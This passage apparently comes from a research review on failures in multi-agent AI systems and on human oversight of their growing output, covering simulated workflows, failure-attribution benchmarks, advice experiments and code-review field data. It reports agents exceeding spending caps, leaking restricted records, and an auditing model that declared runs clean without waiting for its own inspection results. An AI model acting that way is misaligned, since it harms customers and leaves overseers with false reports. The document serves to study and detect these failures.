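An approval agent then received a summary of the review, which had no field for the reviewer's identity. The approval agent learned who had done the work in only 9 runs. In the supplier case, this would be like telling the manager that the contracts have been checked without mentioning that the market analyst checked them. Even so, all the safeguards failed together in only 6 runs. In most of the others, either the reviewer fully identified the problem or some warning remained in the summary.

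The researchers had set up the choice to favour speed. They prompted the legal agent to quote a realistic time of several days and told the orchestrator that meeting the deadline was its main performance measure. When they relaxed the deadline in the orchestrator's instructions, wrongly assigned reviews fell from 23 to 6 out of 30. The 62.1% failure rate therefore applies under these incentives and is not an estimate for contract reviews in general.

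### Spending caps and restricted information

In the compensation workflow, each agent could pay a customer up to $20 without approval, but the customer's total for the quarter was not supposed to exceed $40. Agents exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, in 47 of them through payments that were each permitted individually. In 33 of the 48 runs, the agent making the payment that broke the cap could already see how much the customer had received, so missing information explains only part of the problem.

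The remaining workflow tested access rights. An employee asked an assistant a harmless planning question, and the assistant consulted a specialist with access to confidential records. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. This count depends on the AI judge. A search for the exact confidential entries found only 32 cases, but the agents had paraphrased many of the others. A separate search for telltale phrases matched the judge's verdict in 84 of the 90 runs, which makes the higher figure more credible.

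### What the simulations leave open

The framework also covers two failures from the supplier case that none of these experiments tested, false corroboration and responsibility diffusion. In responsibility diffusion, each agent's record points to another agent for a required check, and no agent performs it. Ma and colleagues define both failures and give examples, but their results do not show how often either occurs.

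The reported failure rates come from situations designed to make failure possible. The experiments used one outage, one contract, and a simulated customer who always sought more money while hiding earlier payments. Real customers, forms and deadlines vary much more. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a failure can recur across models than of how often it occurs in real companies. In four of the five workflows, all ten models produced the main failure at least once. Failures also continued at substantial rates when the researchers reduced or removed the pressure.

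Comparisons between individual models are less reliable, because each model had only 6 to 24 runs for each main result. In the compensation workflow, one run changes a model's failure rate by almost 17 percentage points. No model did best in every workflow, and models that did well in one often did badly in another. A company therefore can't assume that a model with a good result on spending limits will also handle confidential information well.

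The simulations also don't compare the multi-agent system with one agent that does the whole job with all the documents. They can therefore locate a failure at a handoff but can't show how much the company would gain by removing the handoff.

### A catalogue of failures in existing systems

Another way to study failures is to classify what went wrong in recorded runs. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed the most widely used classification, MAST, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* It has 14 types of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and missing or faulty verification. Their collection contains 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%.

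These failure rates are a poor guide to current products, because the systems worked on different tasks and many used models that suppliers have since replaced. The classification remains more useful. Human annotators agreed closely when they applied it (a score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), although a language model labelled most of the runs.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, lists how often each type of failure occurred. The most common were an agent repeating a step (15.7% of failures), acting inconsistently with its own reasoning (13.2%) and not recognising when to stop (12.4%), all of which a single agent can do. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together made up less than 3%. Missing, incomplete or incorrect verification made up about 17%.

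A low share in MAST doesn't mean a failure is harmless or rare in companies. The dropped clause in the supplier case would be hard to notice because the agents still produced a finished memo. Likewise, a discount email can go out on time and still contain a false claim. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline in which later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found any substantial evidence. The paper matches this case to inadequate checking in MAST.

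The MAST classification also fits some arrangements better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that it is based on systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. When agents keep separate records, as they might in different departments, some of its failure types do not apply and new ones appear. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent has the ability it needs.

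Researchers can plant faults to test a particular weakness without waiting for it to occur. Meiklejohn summarises MAS-FIRE, a set of experiments with 15 types of planted fault. When researchers told an agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally, GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness, compared with 70.6% for the generally weaker DeepSeek-V3. The suggested explanation is that GPT-5 follows bad instructions as faithfully as good ones. However, this planted instruction is much cruder than the pressure on the contracts agent, and the scores don't measure how often such faults arise.

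### Finding the agent and the step

After a failure, the manager needs to know which agent was responsible and which step was decisive, as well as the type of failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could identify that agent and step. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer questions requiring web searches, files and other tools.

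The study defines a decisive error as the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts read the logs to find these errors, which took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was uncertain about 15 to 30% of their initial judgements, and the three discussed these cases until they agreed.

The language models did much worse than the experts' consensus. The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), naming the agent is easier because an agent usually acts several times, so a tool can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

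Part of the difficulty was that the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it had received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that, for at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers could not reliably trace the fault from such logs. They built a new benchmark of 220 failures with complete records, including 44 from a system with a single agent. The table compares the results.

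| What the tracing method had | Agent correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: agents' outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues: agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues: complete record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues: complete record, without the task's correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Chen and colleagues: complete record and the ability to rerun steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

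Complete records nearly doubled the accuracy of identifying the faulty step, from 17% to 30.3%. This supports the advice to record what each agent receives as well as what it writes. The method still identified the wrong step about 70% of the time. Being able to rerun the system from a suspected step and test an alternative added only three percentage points.

The fourth row is closer to the manager's situation, because nobody can give her the correct answer for an acquisition. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that real investigations often lack the correct answer, and its experiments leave it out unless otherwise stated. A board may know that the purchase went badly without knowing which recommendation would have been right given the information at the time.

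These benchmarks also define the decisive step differently. Suppose the manufacturer had added an agent to check the final memo against the first drafts, and that agent missed the dropped clause. If keeping the clause in the contracts agent's draft would have prevented the purchase, the definition used by Zhang and colleagues identifies the contracts agent as responsible. Chen and colleagues would instead name the checking agent, because the failure was still avoidable until that agent missed the error. Either answer could help an engineer, but a board that wants to blame a single agent would blame a different one depending on the definition.

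Experts sometimes disagree even when they use the same definition. In the first round of labelling by Chen and colleagues, agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of a tool's apparent mistakes may therefore be defensible answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accounts for this by combining several annotators' views of a failure and also scoring the tool's explanation. However, an AI judge awards the scores, and that judgement is also difficult.

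### An auditor that has to cite its evidence

A person can check a diagnosis more easily if it points to specific steps in the record. Ma and colleagues built an auditing agent that must identify, for each failure it reports, where agents interacted, the first abnormal step, how the problem spread and what harm resulted. It must also quote the record word for word, and a program checks that each quotation and step exists.

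The researchers tested the auditor on 100 runs of their own workflows. The targeted failure had occurred in 44 of these, and the auditor reported a problem in all 44. The program could resolve all the citations in 80 of the auditor's 81 findings. When the same model received only a short request for a free-text audit, it also reported problems in all 44 runs, but the program could resolve the citations in only 42 of its 87 findings. The strict format made the findings easier to check but did not make the model more likely to catch the targeted failure.

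A citation can resolve and still be weak evidence. The program can confirm that the contracts agent wrote a sentence, but a person or another model still has to assess whether that sentence caused the customer's contract to be misjudged.

The auditor also reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs without the targeted failure. These reports may be correct, since a run can contain other failures. In a separate review, another AI model judged all 37 findings from these runs to be supported. But a company using the auditor would need someone to read the additional findings and decide which mattered, and this could add to oversight saturation.

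The perfect detection rate can't be compared directly with the 30.3% for finding a decisive step. The auditor could report several problems instead of having to choose one. It also had the company's policies and access rules, so it could compare what agents did with what they were allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol served as both the auditor and the judge of some of the failures, which could have made the two agree too readily. But DeepSeek V4 Pro also reported problems in all 44 runs when it was the auditor, so the result doesn't depend entirely on one model.

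The researchers gave the auditor 100 runs from the MAST collection to test whether it could read other systems' logs. It made 29 findings, and all their citations could be resolved. In several of the findings, an agent had presented a calculation based on its own assumptions as independent confirmation, which resembles false corroboration. But the researchers did not compare the findings with the collection's labels, so the test doesn't show how many failures the auditor missed.

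The choice of model can matter even when the format is strict. Grok 4.20 Reasoning reported problems in only 18 of the 44 runs with a targeted failure. According to its logs, it sent commands to inspect the record and then declared runs clean before the results arrived. Most of its reports still met the format requirements, so a manager who saw only these would not have known that the auditor had skipped the inspection.

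## Experiments on people advised by several AI agents

Two experiments from 2026 measured how people respond when several AI systems agree or disagree, and a third put people and agents into the same groups. Most research on missed errors and on blame has used a single AI system.

### Three agents that disagree with a person

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) recruited 127 people in the UK and the US for a half-hour online experiment. Each participant rated a statement from −50 (strongly oppose) to +50 (strongly support) and their confidence from 0 to 100. They then discussed the statement in a group chat with three agents, all running on GPT-4o, and updated both ratings after each of four rounds.

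The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. In the majority group, all three agents opposed the participant's opinion throughout. In the minority group, one agent opposed it and two supported it. The diffusion group began like the minority group, but one supporting agent switched to opposing the opinion in the third round and the other in the fourth.

Each participant discussed one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and one value statement, such as one about whether restaurant customers must always tip. The table shows average changes over the four rounds, calculated from the statistical model in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (2026), a fuller paper on the same experiment.

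| Average change in points | Majority | Minority | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of opinion change, value statements | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Size of opinion change, factual statements | 31 | 24 | 18 |
| Net opinion change towards the opposing view, factual statements | 12 | 13 | 3 |
| Rise in confidence, factual statements | 16 | 10 | 20 |

The number of agents that disagreed made almost no difference on value statements. On factual statements, opinions moved furthest in the majority group. By the last round, the average shift in that group was 1.04 standard deviations larger than in the diffusion group and 0.75 larger than in the minority group.

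However, not everyone in the majority group moved towards the three opposing agents. The group's net movement was about the same as that of the minority group, which faced one opposing agent, because some people strengthened their original opinion and most moved in both directions at different times. In the majority group, 46% switched between support and opposition at least once, compared with 26% in the minority group and 37% in the diffusion group, but these differences were not statistically significant.

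The experiment measured changes in participants' opinions, not their accuracy. The agents opposed whatever each participant had said first, so they argued for the truth with some participants and against it with others. Three agents also give more arguments than one, so the design can't separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of what they wrote.

### Early movement and later confidence

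The majority had its effect quickly. After one round, opinions on factual statements had already moved further than in the diffusion group (effect size 0.68), and the size of confidence changes levelled off after the second round. In the diffusion group, confidence was still changing in the last two rounds, as agents changed sides, and it ended higher than in the minority group (effect size 0.77).

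Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even without new information. One participant felt they "must have missed something" when other agents joined the dissenter. If managers react the same way, they could find a log in which the analysts come to agree one by one more persuasive than five matching first drafts, although the first drafts would be better evidence.

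But the result for the diffusion group is fragile. During the first two rounds, this group and the minority group had the same arrangement of agents. Yet by the end of the second round, the diffusion group's confidence had already risen more than the minority group's (effect size 0.59, not significant after correction for multiple comparisons). Much of the final gap of 0.77 may therefore reflect which people happened to be in each group.

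The evidence that a majority makes people more confident is also weaker than the shorter paper suggests. In that paper, Lee and Lee report that the majority raised confidence more than a lone dissenter did in the middle rounds, with effect sizes of 0.67 to 0.80. In the fuller paper, these figures describe how much confidence changed, whether up or down. Confidence rose over time in the majority group, but Lee and Lee found no significant difference between that rise and the rise in either of the other groups.

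Participants rated the agents in the minority group higher for trust and usefulness than the unanimous agents in the majority group, by at least one standard deviation. Some people in the majority group suspected that the agents were following a script. Lee and Lee attribute the higher ratings to the dissenting agent. But two of the three agents in the minority group agreed with the participant, and the dissenter got slightly lower ratings than those two, so participants may simply have preferred agents that shared their opinion.

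### Advice from one, three or five AIs

An earlier study, *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a group of agents could pressure people into agreeing with them. According to Lee and Lee, the effect was strongest with three agents. The experiment concerned opinions, so it couldn't show whether more agents led to better decisions.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested people on questions with known answers. They recruited 348 people through a crowdsourcing site in Japan, of whom 260 took part in the main experiment. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone in a US census profile earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater wanted to see a partner again. Participants made a first prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made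 a final prediction.

Each AI adviser was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases. The advisers were small statistical models called decision trees, not agents in the sense of a language model working in a loop. GPT-4o turned their reasons into readable explanations. The advisers did not see one another's advice, so conformity bias could not have caused their agreement.

People's first predictions were right 64% of the time on average. The benefit of additional advisers depended on the task:

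- On income, average accuracy after advice was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three.
- On dating, median accuracy was 64% with one AI and 68% with three.
- On reoffending, the number of AIs made no significant difference.

Advice from five AIs did not produce significantly better results than advice from one on any task, though the difference on the dating task was close to significant (p = 0.064). Each group had only 26 to 32 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But all the trees were trained on the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped.

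Tsuchiya and Baba also gave 88 other people advice from three AIs with human names, photographs and a conversational style. These personas didn't significantly change accuracy or how often people followed the advice. This is weak evidence that giving analyst agents human personas would not, by itself, make a manager follow their advice more often.

### How people responded to agreement and dissent

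Agreement among the AIs mattered much more than their number. The table shows what people did when most of the three AIs disagreed with their first prediction. The first figure is for unanimous panels and the second is for panels split two to one.

| Unanimous / split panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person switched to the panel's answer | 84% / 44% | 56% / 28% | 63% / 35% |
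| Person was wrong and switched to the right answer | 90% / 46% | 54% / 31% | 59% / 37% |
| Person was right and kept the right answer | 21% / 60% | 42% / 75% | 32% / 65% |

The last row comes closest to false consensus. On income, people who had been right kept their answer only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, compared with 60% when one AI disagreed with the wrong majority. Each person saw few cases of this kind, so the percentages are rough.

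Dissent also made people less willing to accept good advice, as the second row shows. Whether dissent helps therefore depends on how often the panel is right when it disagrees with the person. On the income task, these rates imply that people would get more answers right with a unanimous panel than with a dissenting one if the panel is right in more than about 47% of these disagreements. For the other two tasks, the threshold is about 60%. A manager with good judgement who uses unreliable agents would benefit most from seeing a dissent.

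With five AIs, a single dissenter reduced switching from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. The reduction on income, from 88% to 74%, wasn't significant. Advice improved accuracy when the AIs split four to one, but not when they split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba think near-even splits confused people, which could explain why five AIs were no more useful than three.

Participants' confidence followed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, a unanimous panel of three raised it by 0.4 to 0.5 points and a split panel lowered it by about 0.2. A single dissenter among five did not significantly change confidence. The number of AIs made no consistent difference.

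The researchers did not control when the AIs agreed. Unanimous panels were more common on cases where the available facts pointed clearly to one answer, and they were also right more often. Some of the switching was therefore sensible, and the facts and explanations, rather than the agreement, may have caused some of it. To separate these causes, researchers would have to show some people a case with a unanimous panel and others the same case with a split panel.

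Neither experiment varied how independent the AIs were, so it is still unknown whether correlation neglect, which Enke and Zimmermann found with numerical estimates, also affects how people treat several agents that share a model or source.

### Consensus in groups of people and agents

Agents can also take part in a group as equals. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, members worked in random pairs, each writing a description and then seeing their partner's. The proportion of agents in a group ranged from zero to 75%.

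When agents made up 12.5% of the group, the final descriptions were 8% more similar than in an all-human group. They were 23% less similar when a third of the group were agents, and 15% less similar when half were. When 75% were agents, similarity recovered, but people had moved towards the agents' wording, which consisted of terms such as "triangle" instead of comparisons such as "rabbit". People in this group also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with few agents.

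The experiment had 127 human participants, exactly enough for one group in each of its eight set-ups. Differences between set-ups could therefore partly reflect who was in each group, and the group in which 75% of members were agents had only six people.

The task is also very unlike an organisational decision. An abstract shape has no single correct description, and nobody has to weigh evidence or approve the result. The closest equivalent in the supplier case would be the analysts' choice of words, such as whether they call the customer's contract "secure" or "cancellable after a year". The experiment suggests that people may adopt such wording without fully agreeing with it, but it doesn't show whether they would also approve the purchase.

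### Whether people miss more errors when they have more to review

Oversight saturation implies that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as agents produce more output. A direct test would give people the same amount of time and the same proportion of faulty memos, but vary the number of memos. We found no experiment of this kind with several AI agents.

Tsuchiya and Baba varied the amount of advice, but not the number of outputs people had to check for errors. They attribute the confusion over divided panels to information overload, but participants' ratings of confusion did not differ significantly between one, three and five AIs. Five short explanations are also much less to read than five forty-page reports.

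The closest evidence on missed errors comes from a study of a single coding agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with the agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes passed the automated checks despite a silent defect. Participants readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident.

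Some participants ran only general checks, some never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect, and others had the evidence but misread it. The missing termination clause is also a silent defect, because the memo looks complete without it. Even a manager with only one memo could fail to notice that the clause is missing, so cutting the number of memos would not be enough.

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when the AI had already done well. Some noticed they were checking less only after an obvious failure, such as a citation to an article that didn't exist. These accounts are consistent with oversight saturation, but they don't measure how detection changes with workload.

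Longer records don't necessarily help either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who reviewed a long list of steps taken by a single agent operating a computer missed small errors with serious consequences. Giving the manager every analyst's log might therefore help an investigator after a failure without helping the manager prevent it.

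*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes one person working with a team of agents on three X-ray experiments, though it is not a controlled experiment on such teams. The person caught 12% of the agents' recorded errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. These figures cover only errors that were caught, so they don't show how many went unnoticed. Agents often found problems in code and logs, so the low shares don't prove that the person was overloaded. The person contributed more when an error required scientific judgement or was visible in a chart.

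### Whom people hold responsible

Tsuchiya and Baba found no clear sign that having more AI advisers made people feel less responsible for a decision. After the 50 predictions, they asked participants whether responsibility for the outcome lay with the AI, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Average answers ranged from 0.97 to 1.72, and one participant in the reoffending task wrote, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility." The averages did not differ significantly between one, three and five AIs.

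On the income task, people with three AIs felt less strongly that they had made the decisions on their own initiative (3.14) than people with one AI (3.87) or five (4.21). They did not hold the AIs significantly more responsible. The difference in initiative was the only significant one in 30 comparisons across questions and tasks, so it could easily be due to chance.

The participants were also judging their own decisions, and no one had been harmed. A board judging the manager after a failed purchase would be assessing someone else's decision after a loss. The closest experiment on such outside judgements involves one person and one AI system. In a study in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a hacking case in which one party gave instructions and the other carried them out. The person gave the instructions in some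 versions, and the AI did in others.

When the parties had a medium degree of agency, participants put more blame on whichever one, person or AI, did the hacking. They also considered that party more of a cause and better able to foresee the outcome. If people judge business decisions the same way, they might blame the manager who approved the purchase more than the agents that advised her. But hacking is deliberate wrongdoing, whereas the manager overlooked a clause, and the agents gave her advice rather than instructions.

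We found no experiment on how people divide blame among several agents, an orchestrator and the person who approves their work. A useful experiment would vary the number of agents and how much time the person has to review their output. If observers blamed the person just as much when there was too little time to read the output, this would support Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone.

### How well the results apply to managers

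The experiments on groups of advisers differ from a manager's work in several ways, which don't all bias the results in the same direction.

The participants had little at stake. Lee and Lee paid £4.50 for half an hour, and Tsuchiya and Baba paid $5.50 for about 50 minutes. A manager who could lose her job might check the AIs' advice more carefully. Tsuchiya and Baba reminded participants of the serious consequences of predicting reoffending, and participants followed the AIs less in that task than in the income task. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so the stakes may not be the reason.

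The participants also lacked expertise. They were in Japan and had to predict what Americans earned in about 1994, and Tsuchiya and Baba note that conformity can be stronger in unfamiliar fields. A manager who knows the pump business may resist bad advice about pumps, but she still depends on the contracts agent if she has no legal training. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

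Short exposure could bias the results either way. Over several months, a manager might learn which agents make which mistakes, or she might stop checking because the last ten memos were sound. Neither effect would have had much time to develop in an experiment lasting less than an hour.

The experimental procedures probably made participants judge more independently than a busy manager would. In both experiments on advice, people recorded their own answer before seeing the agents' advice. Tsuchiya and Baba also had their participants identify the facts each AI had relied on, to ensure that they read the explanations. The manager may have no opinion before she opens the memo, and she doesn't have to read the five reports behind it. Unlike the participants, though, she can ask for the contract or postpone the decision.

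## Field data and surveys on the volume and quality of AI output

Workplace records can cover months of reviewers' work alongside their other duties, whereas an experiment might cover an hour. The most detailed records come from software development. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before merging it into the product. The system records who reviewed the change, whether they commented and how long they took. Each pull request ends in a decision to accept or reject someone's work, much like the manager's decision on the memo. But a company can usually undo a bad software change, unlike the purchase of a supplier.

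### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

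AI doesn't account for all of this increase. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so some may have used AI more because they were busier. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though both methods tend to understate an effect that grows over time. The study is good evidence that AI raised output, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

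The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. However, AI may write longer code for the same job.

Reviewers could not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows how reviews changed.

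| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, the shares imply that people commented on around two-thirds more of them than before, while about nine times as many got no human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment at the end as at the start.

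This is close to what the capacity model predicts for reviewers with no time to spare. But engineers could almost certainly manage more than three commented reviews a month. The limit was probably the time they gave to reviewing while they had a target for their own output, and a company can change that. An approval without comments doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless, because someone can read a change closely and have nothing to add.

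Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Across the company, the slowest tenth of pull requests took over 66 hours at the peak in 2025, and this figure then fell. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the same measure rose from 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall wait fell because more changes skipped this kind of review, so a manager who tracked only the overall wait would have wrongly concluded that the reviewers had caught up.

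#### Why the flat revert rate matters

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which suggests that less review did not let many more faults through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, after the researchers adjusted for how busy the developers were. The share of pull requests that the company merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially stable.

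These results are evidence against the simple view that more output and less review produce worse work. In the earlier example with eight agents and one reviewer, the share of memos sent out with an undetected defect rose from 1% to almost 8%. If the revert rate rose with the rate of undetected defects, an increase of that size should have been visible here.

The researchers conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much. Faults may also still be in the code, because a company only reverts a change after someone notices a problem. Revert rates don't capture code that works but is hard to maintain, and the study had no records of defects or service failures.

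The company provided the data but took no part in the analysis, and none of its employees is an author. The first author did the work at Carnegie Mellon University and has since moved to Microsoft, which sells coding tools. The data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new codebases, where the gains were largest.

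By the end of the study, AI tools were writing about 90% of the pull requests and reviewing most of them, so the company loosely resembled a multi-agent pipeline. But the study did not measure whether the AI reviewers tended to miss errors in AI-written code.

### Which work goes unreviewed

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. About 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use received a review from someone other than their author. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use.

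This gap disappeared when the paper weighted its results by contributor, so it may come from who submits the work rather than whether AI wrote it. The company data are consistent with this, since AI-written pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month. Neither result suggests that reviewers approve a change without proper review because AI wrote it. People who submit a lot of work may get less attention for each item, whatever tools they use.

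The most relevant figure for multi-agent systems is the review rate for pull requests from people who run fleets of agents. It fell from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30%. Even the earlier rate was lower than average. Agents running side by side don't necessarily exchange messages, so the figure shows what happens to review when one person directs many agents, not what happens when agents influence one another.

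*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. Among these AI-assisted contributors, those who owned little of the code got their work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The opposite was true for work done without AI. These contributors may have had easier tasks, which the study leaves for later research to test. If they didn't, the lighter review is worrying because they were less likely than core members to spot mistakes themselves.

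### Much more code, slightly more software

Work can also pile up before it reaches anyone. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They distinguish three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out tasks on their own. The table shows how much each kind of activity grew for developers who adopted all three.

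| Activity | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 |

The number of commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release.

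They summarise this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily AI output can replace human effort at the next stage. At zero, it couldn't replace any. A simplified version of their model shows what 0.25 means. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on it afterwards, both set to 1 at the start and given equal weight:

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If human effort stays the same, output rises by 21% when AI doubles the code and by 26% when the supply of code is unlimited. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first doubling. To raise output much further, the company needs more human effort or a way to do without it.

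However, the researchers derived the 0.25 from the same falling pattern it explains, so it isn't independent evidence that people are the bottleneck. Releases may also have grown slowly because developers put more changes into each one, or because much of the new code wasn't worth releasing.

App store data give some support to the last possibility. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

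The design supports a causal claim better than a plain before-and-after comparison. The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier. The two groups' activity had followed similar trends before adoption, and the researchers also applied the method to coding tools without AI as a check. But they didn't assign the tools at random, and a developer may adopt one just as a large project begins. Wharton's Mack Institute and the Chicago AI Incubator partly funded the study. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools, supplied usage data. The study counts what developers produced with agents and doesn't examine whether the agents worked together.

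The same shortage of human time had different outcomes in the two studies. On GitHub, much of the additional work never became a release, while at the company most of it went into the product because the company relaxed its review. Only the second is oversight saturation in the sense that matters to the manager, because unread memos do no harm until somebody approves them.

### The queue at curl

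The maintainers of curl tried to review security reports promptly and to read each one before approving it. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. Anyone can report a security flaw in it, and a small team has to decide whether each report is right and how serious the problem is. Because every report gets a verdict, curl's figures show the quality of the reports as well as their volume.

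In 2019, the curl project began paying bounties for genuine vulnerability reports. By mid-2025 it had spent over $90,000 on 81 vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), but the submissions were getting worse. About two reports a week arrived in the first half of 2025. About 20% were worthless AI output, and only about 5% identified a genuine vulnerability. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week* (16 January 2026).

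The project stopped paying bounties at the end of that month. LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* quotes two of Stenberg's reasons, the "serious mental toll" of debunking bad reports and his feeling that many reporters exaggerated their findings in bad faith.

#### Better reports, more work

Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that within weeks the worthless submissions had gone and the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15 to 16%, around its level before AI. But reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025, and by April one came in every 20 hours (*Daniel's week*, 18 April 2026).

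One report every 20 hours is 8.4 a week, so with 15.5% confirmed, the team was finding about 1.3 real vulnerabilities a week, up from 0.1 a week in the first half of 2025. The team also had to dismiss more reports that turned out not to be vulnerabilities, 7.1 a week compared with 1.9 before, even though a larger share of the reports was correct.

The experience of curl fits Naito's point that accurate output also creates work. A correct report takes more work than a worthless one, because somebody has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, find out when it entered the code and publish an advisory. In May 2026, Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on the queue of security reports and that his wife had, for the first time, voiced concern about his hours. In *Daniel's week* (5 June 2026), he apologised for neglecting other people's proposed changes. Counting only security reports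 would miss this effect, because proposed changes are in a different queue.

It isn't clear why the quality improved. Between late January and early March, the project ended its payments, moved its reports to another platform and moved them back, while AI tools were also getting better. Any of these changes could have contributed. Projects other than curl are also seeing the new volume. In what Stenberg calls an unscientific poll, people from more than two dozen of them, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the trend.

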